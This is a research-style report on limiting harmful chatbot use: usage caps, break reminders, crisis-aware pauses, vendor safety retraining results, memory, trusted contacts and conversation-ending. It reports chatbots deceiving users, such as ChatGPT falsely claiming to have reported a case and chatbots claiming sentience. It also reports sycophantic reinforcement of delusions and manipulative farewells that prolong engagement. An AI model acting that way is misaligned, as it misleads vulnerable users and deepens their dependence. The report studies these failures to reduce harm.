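| Usage display | Bing's turn counter (2023); Claude's Reflect dashboard (2026) | Each reply, or whenever the user opens it | No published results for chatbots |
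| Break reminder | ChatGPT, since August 2025 | A long session, of unstated length | No published results for chatbots; about 1% of long online gambling sessions ended at a similar message |
| User-set limit | Claude's optional quiet hours | A time the user chose in advance | In a small gambling experiment, a reminder raised adherence to a money limit from 43% to 90% |
| Enforced pause | Norway's state gambling operator | One hour of continuous play | Longer pauses kept players away for longer, but they bet as much when they came back |
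| Hard cap on turns | Bing (2023) | Five turns in a conversation, later 30 | No published results on users' wellbeing |
| Daily cap | Bing (2023); online games in China, for minors | 50 turns a day, later 300; 90 minutes of play a day | No fall in heavy gaming in China |

No published trial appears to have tested break reminders or a cap on chatbot use. Several trials have instead set a minimum amount of use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that the 28-day ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI sent participants daily reminders to start a conversation.

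Fortune (2026) reports on a much larger experiment that also added chatbot use instead of limiting it. Half of the 12,365 participants were asked to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the others, and spent less time with friends and family in person. A study this large can detect differences too small to matter to most individuals. It gives some reason to expect that fewer personal conversations would help people, but not that a limit would achieve this, because someone who reaches a limit may open another chatbot.

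### Messages that users can dismiss

A usage display leaves every decision to the user. In 2023 Microsoft put a turn counter and stoplights under each reply from its Bing chatbot to show users when they would have to start a new topic. Evidence from phones suggests that such features may be more popular than effective. The app maker Niagara Launcher tested a tool that interrupts people while they use apps they want to use less. Its *Usage Breaker Results* reports that over 91% of users kept the tool and most became more aware of their habits, but unwanted use fell by only about six minutes a day, which was not statistically significant.

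ChatGPT's break reminder began in August 2025 and applies to all users. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up question about whether this is a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither is labeled as a way to end the session. OpenAI says it will adjust the reminders so that they feel natural and helpful, but making them less annoying may also make them easier to ignore.

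Online gambling provides the best evidence on such messages. Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, studied a website that showed players a message after 1,000 consecutive slot games, or about an hour. The original message gave the number of games played and asked whether the player wanted to continue. Of the 11,232 sessions that reached it, 75 (0.67%) ended there. The website later added that few people play for so long, that the chance of winning does not increase with time, and that a break often helps. About 1.4% of the sessions that reached the new message ended there.

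The better wording roughly doubled a very small effect. In an earlier study by the same researchers, five of about 4,200 long sessions ended at exactly 1,000 games before the website introduced a message, and 45 did afterwards. These counts omit anyone who played a few more games before leaving, so they may understate the benefit. But if ChatGPT's reminder worked as well as the better gambling message, only about one reminder in 70 would end a session immediately.

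### Limits that users choose

A reminder may work better when it refers to a decision the user has already made. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2016) describes an experiment by Stewart and Wohl in which 59 students set a spending limit and then played a slot machine in virtual reality. About 90% of those who saw a message when they reached their limit kept to it (26 of 29), compared with 43% of those who saw no message (13 of 30). The interruption did not increase their craving to continue.

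Most people will not set a limit unless someone asks them to. In another experiment in the same review, all 20 students prompted to set a time limit did so, but only one of the other 23 did. The prompted students also gambled for less time. Quiet hours hidden in a chatbot's settings menu may therefore help very few people.

Both experiments were small and took place in simulated casinos, and the best-known result concerns money, not time. People also find it hard to keep limits that they can easily undo. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes someone who could not stop using ChatGPT despite repeatedly deleting their account and chats. A deployer could let users tighten a limit at once but make them wait a day to loosen it. If the woman going through a divorce chose at lunchtime to stop at midnight, she could not undo that choice at 11:55 pm.

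The chatbot can also undermine the user's decision to stop. Several people whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed told their chatbots to end the conversation and got another message in return. A deployer that offers time limits should make sure its chatbot doesn't answer a goodbye with a new question.

### Pauses that users cannot skip

Before the study by Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021), Norway's state gambling operator, Norsk Tipping, already made online players pause for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* describes how the researchers randomly assigned Norsk Tipping's players to pauses of 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes. Players could not avoid a pause by opening a second session. Over five weeks, 21,129 players experienced 156,989 pauses.

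After the 90-second pause, half of the players were gambling again within about half a minute. The median wait was 1.6 minutes after a five-minute pause and about 6.5 minutes after a 15-minute pause. After a quarter of the 15-minute pauses, players stayed away for at least another 40 minutes.

The message's design also affected how long players stayed away after the pause. Adding a log-out button lengthened that time by 24%. Removing the countdown and showing players their wins and losses together lengthened it by 66%, but showing wins and losses had no significant effect when the countdown remained. A chatbot should probably keep the countdown anyway, because someone in distress may find it harder to wait without knowing how long the pause will last.

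Longer pauses did not change how much people bet in the hour after they returned. Typical bets fell by about 20% in every group, probably because a more ordinary hour tends to follow an unusually intense hour of gambling. The study had no group without pauses, and it did not compare total playing time over the month. Someone who stays away for 22 minutes instead of two might gamble for just as long and go to bed 20 minutes later.

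Pauses may even increase the desire to continue. Hopfgartner and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which 141 students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes. Those who then had an eight-minute break reported the most craving, followed by those who had a three-minute break and those who had none. Harris and Griffiths discuss a theory that interrupting a habitual behaviour creates an unpleasant urge to complete it. Norwegian players took longer to return after longer pauses, which we would not expect if they felt more craving, but they did not report how they felt. A chatbot could reduce the risk by giving a few minutes' warning before a pause and letting the user finish a thought.

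### Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations

The clearest example of a hard cap in a chatbot is the one Microsoft placed on Bing in 2023. Soon after Microsoft released the chatbot to a limited group of testers, long conversations produced alarming replies. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports that Bing insisted to one user that their marriage was unhappy and scolded another for correctly saying the year was 2023. Microsoft found that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model.

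In February 2023, Microsoft limited users of Bing's chat to five turns per conversation and 50 per day. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier messages from the model's input.

The cap was unpopular, and within days Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* responded to requests for longer chats by announcing an increase to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. Digital Trends reported a later increase to 10 and 120, which a Microsoft executive linked to progress on quality. By 1 June the limits were 30 and 300, as Okemwa (2023) reported in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Conversations could then be twice as long as those that had confused the model in February.

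Microsoft introduced the cap to control its model, not to protect people from overuse. A deployer could still use this approach when it discovers a fault in long conversations and needs time to fix it. Only the daily cap limited a user's overall exposure. The 60 messages the woman sent on one Sunday would have exceeded the original daily limit of 50, but not the June limit of 300.

### Daily limits on gaming in China

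In November 2019, China ordered online game companies to limit under-18s to 90 minutes of play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to shut them out overnight. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play from the 11 weeks before the rules took effect and the 11 weeks after. It defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week.

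The average weekly share of accounts with heavy play rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, an increase below the threshold for practical importance that the researchers had set in advance. Many other countries saw similar or larger rises over the same period, so the rules probably did not cause the increase. Heavy play also did not fall after China tightened the limits in 2021 to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

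These percentages cover accounts in general, while the rules applied only to minors. If minors held a tenth of the heavy accounts and the rules stopped heavy gaming on all of them, the overall share would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.69%, a drop that a general rise in gaming could easily have hidden. The study therefore doesn't show that the limits failed for every child, but it provides no evidence that they reduced heavy gaming overall.

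Minors could have avoided the limits by borrowing an adult's account, hiding their location or choosing games that did not comply. Zendle and colleagues found no surge in new accounts, but that measure would miss teenagers who used a parent's existing account. Minors could use the same workarounds with chatbots. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors also depends on knowing which users are minors.

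### What carries over to chatbots

Findings about how people respond to interruptions are the most likely to carry over from gambling to chatbots. People often dismiss messages when they can, few set limits unprompted, and a 90-second pause barely interrupts anyone. The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over, and some may not hold even for gambling. McAuliffe, Edson and colleagues (2021), in *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, reviewed 86 studies and found no tool with unambiguous evidence that it works, though breaks showed some promise. They also found signs that researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones. The jump from 43% to 90% comes from a small experiment, so it might well shrink in a larger one.

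The triggers for limits also need to change. Gambling researchers have mostly studied single long sessions, but the survey by Milton and colleagues suggests that frequent use may be the better warning sign for chatbots. A deployer could therefore offer to help someone set a limit after 20 nights of use in a month, even if no session was long.

The largest difference between interrupting a gambler and interrupting a chatbot user is what each may lose. A player who cannot use a slot machine for 15 minutes loses a chance to gamble and probably saves money, but a chatbot user may be cut off while disclosing a suicide plan for the first time.

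### The dispute over "not human" reminders

Several US states require chatbots to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that such reminders could be ineffective or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasons.

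People in relationships with chatbots generally know that their companions are not human and become attached anyway, but the policy assumes that they become attached because they forget this. One man whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had a romantic relationship with a persona he had created. He knew it was a program, but his heart still beat faster when he talked to it.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also suspect that reminders that a chatbot is not human could deepen attachment. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A reminder could also sadden an isolated person whose only companion is the chatbot. In the worst case, they fear it could encourage someone to try to join the chatbot in its own reality, a wish that one young person who died by suicide had expressed in a final message.

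The claim that awareness does not prevent attachment has good support. The predicted harms are plausible but largely untested, because they are inferred from research on disclosure, loneliness and individual deaths. Interviewed in *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo calls for research on how to word and time reminders.

Reminders make more sense for people who are mistaken about the chatbot. In the logs of the 19 harmed users, chatbots often claimed or implied that they were sentient, and some users believed them. Allan Brooks believed ChatGPT when it falsely claimed to have reported his case to human reviewers, and an accurate reminder might have corrected that belief. However, a reminder may do little once a false belief has become a delusion.

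A deployer could therefore issue reminders in response to mistakes instead of at fixed intervals. If the chatbot has claimed to have feelings, its next message should correct the claim. If the user asks whether anyone else is reading, the answer should be accurate and specific. Where the law requires a notice at fixed intervals, the deployer can still word it plainly and add that the user is welcome to continue. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations, so a notice at the start of a session may be safer than one just after a painful disclosure.

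### When a chatbot is someone's only support

A cap can also cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to. Vecchione and colleagues cite figures showing that 60% of US therapists were not taking new patients in 2022 and the average wait for behavioural health services was 48 days in 2025. Some of their participants used chatbots at hours when a therapist was unavailable. One said of her situation, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't." A message advising her to call a friend would be useless, and perhaps hurtful.

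This is a good argument against some limits but not all, because a chatbot can be the only support available and still make things worse. Another participant said that a chatbot's constant questions "really made me spiral worse", and that a later conversation with a human therapist resolved the problem. A man who had regularly used a chatbot for hours at a time felt something like withdrawal when he cut back.

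The length of the interruption matters most. A 15-minute pause at 1 am leaves the woman alone for 15 minutes, while a daily cap could leave her alone for the rest of the night. Bing's cap would also have cleared the conversation, forcing her to explain everything again. Morrin notes that repairing a strained relationship in psychotherapy is linked to better results. A chatbot that pauses should therefore save the conversation and continue it when the user returns.

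### A pause that gives way in a crisis

The following rule pauses ordinary use but is designed never to end a crisis conversation. Nobody has tested it, and the times are illustrative.

1. Count the time between messages, but count no gap as more than five minutes. End a session after 30 minutes without a message.
2. After an hour, or at a stopping time the user has chosen, show a reminder with the buttons "Stop for now" and "Keep talking".
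3. After two hours, pause for 15 minutes. Give five minutes' warning, show a countdown and save the conversation.
4. Before any pause, check recent messages and any safety notes from earlier conversations for signs of crisis. If the signs are unclear, postpone the pause and ask the user what they mean.
5. If the user may be in danger, suspend every limit for at least 24 hours, including message quotas that exist only to save money.
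6. Put an "I need to talk now" button on the pause screen. It reopens the conversation at once, without asking for a reason.
7. If the crisis check is not working, show reminders but do not pause anyone.

Here is how the rule would apply to the woman on two different nights.

| Time | An ordinary night | The night before a court hearing |
|---|---|---|
| 11 pm | She starts writing about her lawyer. | She starts writing about the hearing. |
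| Midnight | She sees a reminder and chooses "Keep talking". | She sees a reminder and chooses "Keep talking". |
| 12:40 am | She is still writing about her lawyer. | She writes, "I just want to be done with all of it." The chatbot asks whether she is thinking about suicide, and she says yes. All limits stop. |
| 12:55 am | She sees a warning that a pause will begin in five minutes. | The chatbot stays with her and helps her reach crisis support. |
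| 1 am | The check finds no sign of crisis, and the pause begins. | The conversation continues. |
| 1:15 am | She can return, but may have gone to bed. | The conversation continues for as long as she needs it. |

If she had answered that she only meant the divorce, the pause would have gone ahead at 1 am. The deployer might also involve a trusted contact if she had agreed to one in advance, but it should keep the conversation open while doing so. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a trusted contact feature for adult ChatGPT users.

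The crisis check will make mistakes, but a false alarm only lets someone skip a break. Suppose 20,000 users reach the two-hour mark in a week and 200 of them are in crisis. A check that finds 90% of crises and wrongly flags 1% of other users would pause 20 people in crisis and let 198 others skip a break. With a lower threshold, it might find 98% of crises and wrongly flag 10% of other users. The deployer should choose the lower threshold, because it would pause only four people in crisis, and the 1,980 others who skipped a break could probably do without it.

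The button is for people the check still misses. Some users will press it just to avoid the pause, and the deployer should accept this, because asking for proof of distress would deter people who need to talk. If someone uses the button often, the deployer should look more closely at how they are doing rather than remove the button.

The exemption should cover danger to life, not every sign of mental illness. For someone with mania who has barely slept, an unlimited conversation may be part of the danger, and a pause at night might help. But pauses alone would not have been enough for Allan Brooks, who spent about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT. The rule would have interrupted him about seven times in that period, and after each pause he could have returned to a chatbot that still praised his discovery.

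## Changing replies, memory and referral to other people

Besides limiting time and messages, a deployer can change the chatbot's replies, control what it remembers, and help users reach other people. OpenAI and Anthropic have published test results for several of these measures, but the tests mostly measure whether replies follow the company's own policy, not whether users are better off.

### Kind replies that don't seek a relationship

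A chatbot can be kind without acting as if it needs the user. The example replies below are for the woman going through a divorce, and nobody has tested their wording.

| Situation | Reply to avoid | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| She asks whether the chatbot missed her | "I've been waiting for you all day." | "I'm not running between your messages, so I can't miss you. How was the hearing?" |
| She suspects her sister of helping her husband's lawyer | "Trust your instincts." | "That would be a painful thing to believe. I can't tell whether it's true. What else might explain what you saw?" |
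| She writes that only the chatbot understands her | "I'll always be here for you." | "I'm glad that writing helps. Is there a friend you could tell some of this to?" |
| She says good night | "Before you go, there's something I never told you." | "Good night." |

The plain goodbye costs a company almost nothing except engagement. Flourish, the wellness app that De Freitas and colleagues tested, managed without manipulative farewells.

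Warmth is harder to adjust, because attachment was highest at moderate warmth in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A company that makes an affectionate persona less warm should measure attachment afterwards instead of assuming that the change made it safer.

A chatbot that isn't running between messages can't truthfully claim to have missed anyone. But nobody knows enough to say that no AI could ever have experiences. ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* reports that Anthropic does not claim its models are sentient and is unsure whether AI welfare is possible. A deployer can therefore prevent the chatbot from making specific false claims, such as having had a childhood or a lonely afternoon, and have it say that it is uncertain whether AI can have experiences.

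### Responding to delusions without agreeing

Someone who has not slept for two nights may write cheerfully that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and might reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. The company wanted ChatGPT to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. A filter for suicide and self-harm would miss this message because it mentions neither.

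OpenAI later published a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the user's fear, then writes, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It suggests ways to calm down, such as naming five things the user can see, and recommends a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. This is far better than agreeing with the belief, though clinicians may disagree about whether to deny it so directly. The team that treated the young man who called his chatbot Noah avoided arguing about whether the chatbot's advice was right.

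The sample reply ends by inviting the user to keep talking and asking what feels most frightening. Another sample, a reply to a user who prefers AI to people, encourages human connection, then asks what makes conversations with ChatGPT feel easier. Both questions might bring out something useful, but they also prolong the conversation, which is a problem if the user has already been writing for nine hours.

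It is especially hard for a model to stop agreeing with a user partway through a conversation. In late 2025, Anthropic tested this by having its models continue unfinished conversations that older Claude models had started. When users had described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 4.1. In a similar test of sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic did not limit its selection to conversations in which the older model had behaved badly, so some may have needed little correction.

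Anthropic attributes the gap between the two models to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku to challenge users more, which could feel excessive, and had reduced this in Opus. But when another model played the user from the first message, Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Avoiding sycophancy from the start and stopping it once it has begun therefore seem to be different abilities, and a deployer needs a model with both. Anthropic has released newer models since these tests.

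### OpenAI's October 2025 retraining

The largest published attempt to change a chatbot's replies on these subjects is OpenAI's update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians helped over several months, for instance by writing ideal replies and rating the model's. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas, trained the model on them, and released the update on 3 October 2025. OpenAI then measured the results in three ways.

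| Area | Replies that complied with policy in automated tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Fall in failures in those tests | Estimated fall in failures in real conversations | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

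The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found clear improvement, but much less than the automated tests found for psychosis and reliance. The gap is harder to explain because the clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, not with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI had already reported that the August version gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If the October version then cut the remaining poor replies by 65%, the total fall from GPT-4o would be about 74%, rather than the 39% the clinicians found. The measures used different conversations, so they need not match, but the clinicians may also have applied a stricter standard than the automated grader.

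The way OpenAI chose the test cases also inflates the automated gains. According to *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), part of OpenAI's safety documentation for the model, the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If a teacher retests a student on only the questions the student got wrong, the score will probably improve even if the student has learned nothing, because some of the mistakes were bad luck. Luck may explain part of the rise from 27% to 92%, but not all of it.

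The scores also depend on the version of the test. The addendum gave the August model 50.7% on emotional reliance. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave the same model 68.8%, while the October model's score rose by one point. Neither model had changed, but the apparent gain from retraining shrank from 47 points to 30.

Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If they considered half of the replies undesirable, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, which is moderate agreement at best. Because clinicians disagreed on roughly a quarter of the replies, a model cannot satisfy all of them.

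OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The published chart covers users who ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm. The result is good evidence of progress on the weakness OpenAI had admitted in August, but weak evidence of how the models would handle a three-week delusional spiral in which the user never asks for anything forbidden.

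### Why a compliant reply may not help

The automated tests mainly measure the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policy forbids, so a polite, cautious reply can pass even if it is useless. If the woman writes at 1 am that she cannot go on, and the chatbot expresses sympathy and gives her a crisis number, the reply gets the same score whether she then calls the number, goes to sleep or hurts herself.

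ChatGPT advised Sophie Rottenberg to see a professional, which would satisfy most policies. But it failed to ask why she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, and a grader that checks only for forbidden content would not penalise that failure.

OpenAI also wrote the policy, trained the model to follow it and used another model to grade the results. Such training is likely to raise the score whether or not the policy is good for users. The clinicians were a more independent check, but they too judged the replies rather than what happened to users. The results are reasonable evidence that ChatGPT became less likely to encourage suicide, delusions and dependence, but they do not show that fewer users came to harm.

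### Improvements that later models partly lost

A deployer cannot assume that a new model will keep its predecessor's improvements. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. Its failure rate on the mental health test was 11.7%, roughly double the October model's 5.6%, and its failure rate on emotional reliance was 5.5%, up from 1.4%. Both rates were still far below those of the August model.

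Early measurements with real users were less clear. They showed slightly better performance on mental health and worse performance on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI said its prepared tests resemble a worst case, typically a very long conversation in which an older model has already given bad replies. Measurements of real use reflect ordinary behaviour, but bad replies are so rare that a small trial gives only a rough estimate.

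OpenAI has since added tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says these are harder than fixed conversations, some of which had become too easy to show further progress. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that on the self-harm version, which is designed to provoke failures, compliant replies fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with the August 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate tripled. OpenAI released the model after a trial with real users showed no increase in bad replies, and promised to investigate why the two results differed.

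### Sending a conversation to a safer model

A company that offers several models can transfer a sensitive conversation to the one that handles it best. OpenAI had begun doing this by October 2025. According to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*, ChatGPT sent such requests to GPT-5 Instant even when the user had chosen the slower GPT-5 Thinking.

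The faster model was preferable because it was the only one OpenAI had retrained. In the November tests, the October version of GPT-5 Instant complied with the mental health policy in 94.4% of cases, compared with 46.6% for GPT-5 Thinking. A model's general ability is therefore a poor predictor of how safely it responds to someone with delusions.

Routing works only if a detector recognises the conversation in time. Even then, the new model receives the earlier messages, so if the previous model has spent 300 messages confirming a conspiracy theory, its replacement has to change course. Anthropic's models did this well in conversations about mental health struggles but poorly in those involving sycophancy. A deployer should therefore test the safer model on conversations that have already gone wrong. It should also tell users about the switch, since a sudden change of tone can upset someone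 who is attached to the first model.

### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that give ChatGPT context without relying on its ordinary memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note and how much earlier context to consider. When a note is relevant to a later conversation, ChatGPT can calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest a safer alternative. OpenAI does not specify how long it keeps the notes.

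Suppose the woman writes on Monday that she wants to die, and on Thursday asks how to change her will quickly. Many people change their wills during a divorce, so the second message would be unremarkable on its own. With the note, ChatGPT could ask how she is doing before it helps with the will. It should still help, since the divorce may be her only reason for changing it.

OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement in safe responses could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The starting rate could not have been above about 67%, because a 50% improvement would then take it past 100%.

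| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation: suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation: harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations: suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations: harm to others | 52% | 66% |

If these are relative improvements in the share of safe responses, ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm tests before the update. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably much lower.

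The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety, higher than for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, so the safeguard does not seem to make ordinary use worse. OpenAI was still using a similar safeguard in September, when its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations.

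### Memory that deepens attachment

Ordinary chatbot memory serves a different purpose. It may store the name of the woman's lawyer, but also a pet name, a private joke and the date of her first conversation with the chatbot. Storing the lawyer's name saves her time, while the other details make the chatbot seem more like a partner with whom she shares a past.

Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap chatbots' memory between sessions when conversations are emotionally supportive, because they think memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. This is plausible, but memory made little difference in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. A cap would also force people to retell painful events.

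A narrower limit on memory seems more sensible. A deployer could let the chatbot remember practical facts, such as the date of a hearing, but not pet names, promises or relationship anniversaries. The deployer should keep safety notes in a separate store that the persona cannot use to create intimacy. Otherwise, the chatbot could turn a note that a user felt suicidal in March into "I was there for you on your darkest night."

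The two kinds of memory also need different controls. If the woman turns off personal memory, she may reasonably assume that the company keeps nothing about earlier chats. A deployer that still keeps safety notes should say so next to the setting, state how long it keeps them, and let her correct mistakes. Without corrections, someone who wrote a suicide scene for a novel could get weeks of overcautious replies because the scene was mistakenly treated as a sign of risk.

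### Crisis lines and safety plans

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line for their country, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a banner that a separate detector displays, so it doesn't depend on Claude's reply. The banner lists local helplines and links to a free, anonymous safety plan from the nonprofit Koko. The plan takes about five minutes and records the user's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Anthropic recommends that users make the plan when they feel steadier.

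The user can dismiss the banner, which then doesn't reappear for about two hours. Anthropic accepts false alarms because it would rather offer help that someone doesn't need than miss someone who does. An unnecessary banner does little harm, since it exposes no private information and doesn't affect the user's account. Anthropic also shows the banner to people who are worried about someone else, and for fiction about suicide. When the banner appears, Claude is supposed to continue the conversation supportively instead of ending it with a phone number.

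Platformer points out that users can easily ignore a hotline number. OpenAI's account of its many referrals in the Raine case suggests that repeating the number may not be enough either. After the first referral, a chatbot could ask what makes calling difficult. If a user is afraid to speak aloud because her children are asleep, it could suggest texting. If she doesn't know how to begin, it could help her write the first sentence.

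*AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), an independent assessment by Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for use by teenagers. The testers found that the handling of explicit references to suicide and self-harm had improved, but they judged all four products unsafe across the wider range of mental health conditions that affect young people.

In March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. Claude offered a direct way to call or text 988 and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. But Common Sense Media found that Claude could not reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer the user elsewhere. That judgment matters most for someone like the woman, who for most of the six weeks is lonely and tired but not in immediate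 danger.

For such users, Shi and colleagues propose occasional prompts to share the same concern with a friend, relative or clinician. They also want chatbots to notify users when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. A prompt that refers to a real person is probably more useful than a general message. For example, "Would you like help writing to your sister?" gives the woman something to do, if her sister is safe to contact.

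### Trusted contacts

A crisis line requires the user to act. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can alert someone else:

1. An adult user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation.
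3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, with a target of less than an hour.
4. If the reviewers find a serious concern, the contact receives a brief message that self-harm came up and advice on how to check in. The message contains no transcript.

Both people must agree in advance, and either can withdraw later. The warning gives the user a chance to get in touch with the contact first. It could lead some people to stop confiding in ChatGPT or to remove the contact, but a secret alert would probably damage trust more when the user found out.

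Consent can become outdated. Suppose the woman named her husband as her contact in January, before he left. An alert in March would tell him that self-harm had come up in her chats, and he could use that in the custody dispute. A deployer should ask users to confirm their contact every few months, and again after they mention a separation or abuse.

A voluntary feature also reaches few people unless many enrol. In the earlier example of a million users, 1,215 people in crisis and 499 others remained flagged after two checks. If 5% of users had a trusted contact and the reviewers were as accurate as the second check, they would alert the contacts of about 61 people in crisis and 25 people who were not. Most gamblers in the experiments on limits did not set a limit until someone asked them to, so a deployer should offer the feature during sign-up rather than in a settings menu.

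An hour may be too long when someone has already begun to harm themselves. The chatbot must give emergency numbers at once and keep encouraging the user to call during the review. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. China's rules, by contrast, require providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in clear danger.

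### Alerts to parents

Teenagers do not decide whether ChatGPT alerts a parent with a linked account. The case for overriding privacy is stronger for a teenager than for an adult, and Matthew Raine's testimony shows how little a family may know. But a teenager who expects an alert may stop mentioning suicide, or use an account that no parent has linked. The October 2026 report that ChatGPT's alerts had failed is another reason for families not to treat the absence of an alert as proof that a child is well.

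A teenager who writes about violence at home could be worse off if the alert goes to a parent who is responsible for it. In 2025 OpenAI was exploring a way for teenagers to choose a trusted emergency contact under parental oversight. If a teenager reports abuse, a deployer should have a trained reviewer decide whom to contact, with advice from child protection specialists, instead of sending the usual alert automatically.

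A company also needs a way for people to report risks that its detector missed. Anthropic's protocol covers concerns reported by users and other people, and bases the response on how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is. Such a procedure might have helped Brooks, whose detailed complaint to OpenAI received only general replies. A sister who notices that the woman has stopped sleeping could also use it, though the company should not reveal anything from the chats to her.

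### Letting the chatbot end a conversation

Anthropic has also given some Claude models the ability to end a conversation. ETCentric reports that the company considers this an extreme measure for rare cases. Anthropic developed the feature to protect the models' possible welfare, not users, so it is not evidence that ending a conversation helps someone who is distressed or delusional.

If a chatbot ends a conversation with a user in crisis, it could confirm a belief that nobody will stay. Morrin's comparison with a therapist who walks out applies here. Even a suicide threat aimed at the chatbot should not cause it to leave, and a deployer should turn off its ability to end conversations whenever a crisis check is positive or unclear.

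Closing a thread is easier to justify when the model can no longer change course. If a chatbot has endorsed a man's delusion for days, and a safer model also fails to correct it, further replies may do more harm than stopping. Before closing the thread, the chatbot should say that its earlier replies were unreliable, suggest a particular person he could talk to, and leave crisis support on the screen. He should be able to save a copy of the conversation, because a doctor may later need to read it. The next conversation should begin with a safety note about what went wrong, because otherwise he could paste in the old theory and receive the same praise.

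## Reducing or ending access without adding distress

Users lose far less when a chatbot closes one conversation than when a deployer retires the model or shuts down the service. The deployer may have good reasons to do either, but people who rely on the chatbot can lose a source of comfort, a daily routine and the place where they would normally take their distress. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, separation distress rose over four weeks in people who talked to a chatbot for only five to ten minutes a day.

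Namvarpour and colleagues collected Reddit accounts of such losses from 3,930 posts that a language model had classified as probably by teenagers. One user described a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. Another considered a character dead after an update changed its personality. A third user had managed their mental health with an app, then lost access because of an age limit. These accounts don't show how common such reactions are, because the classifier only inferred the users' ages and people in distress may be more likely to post.

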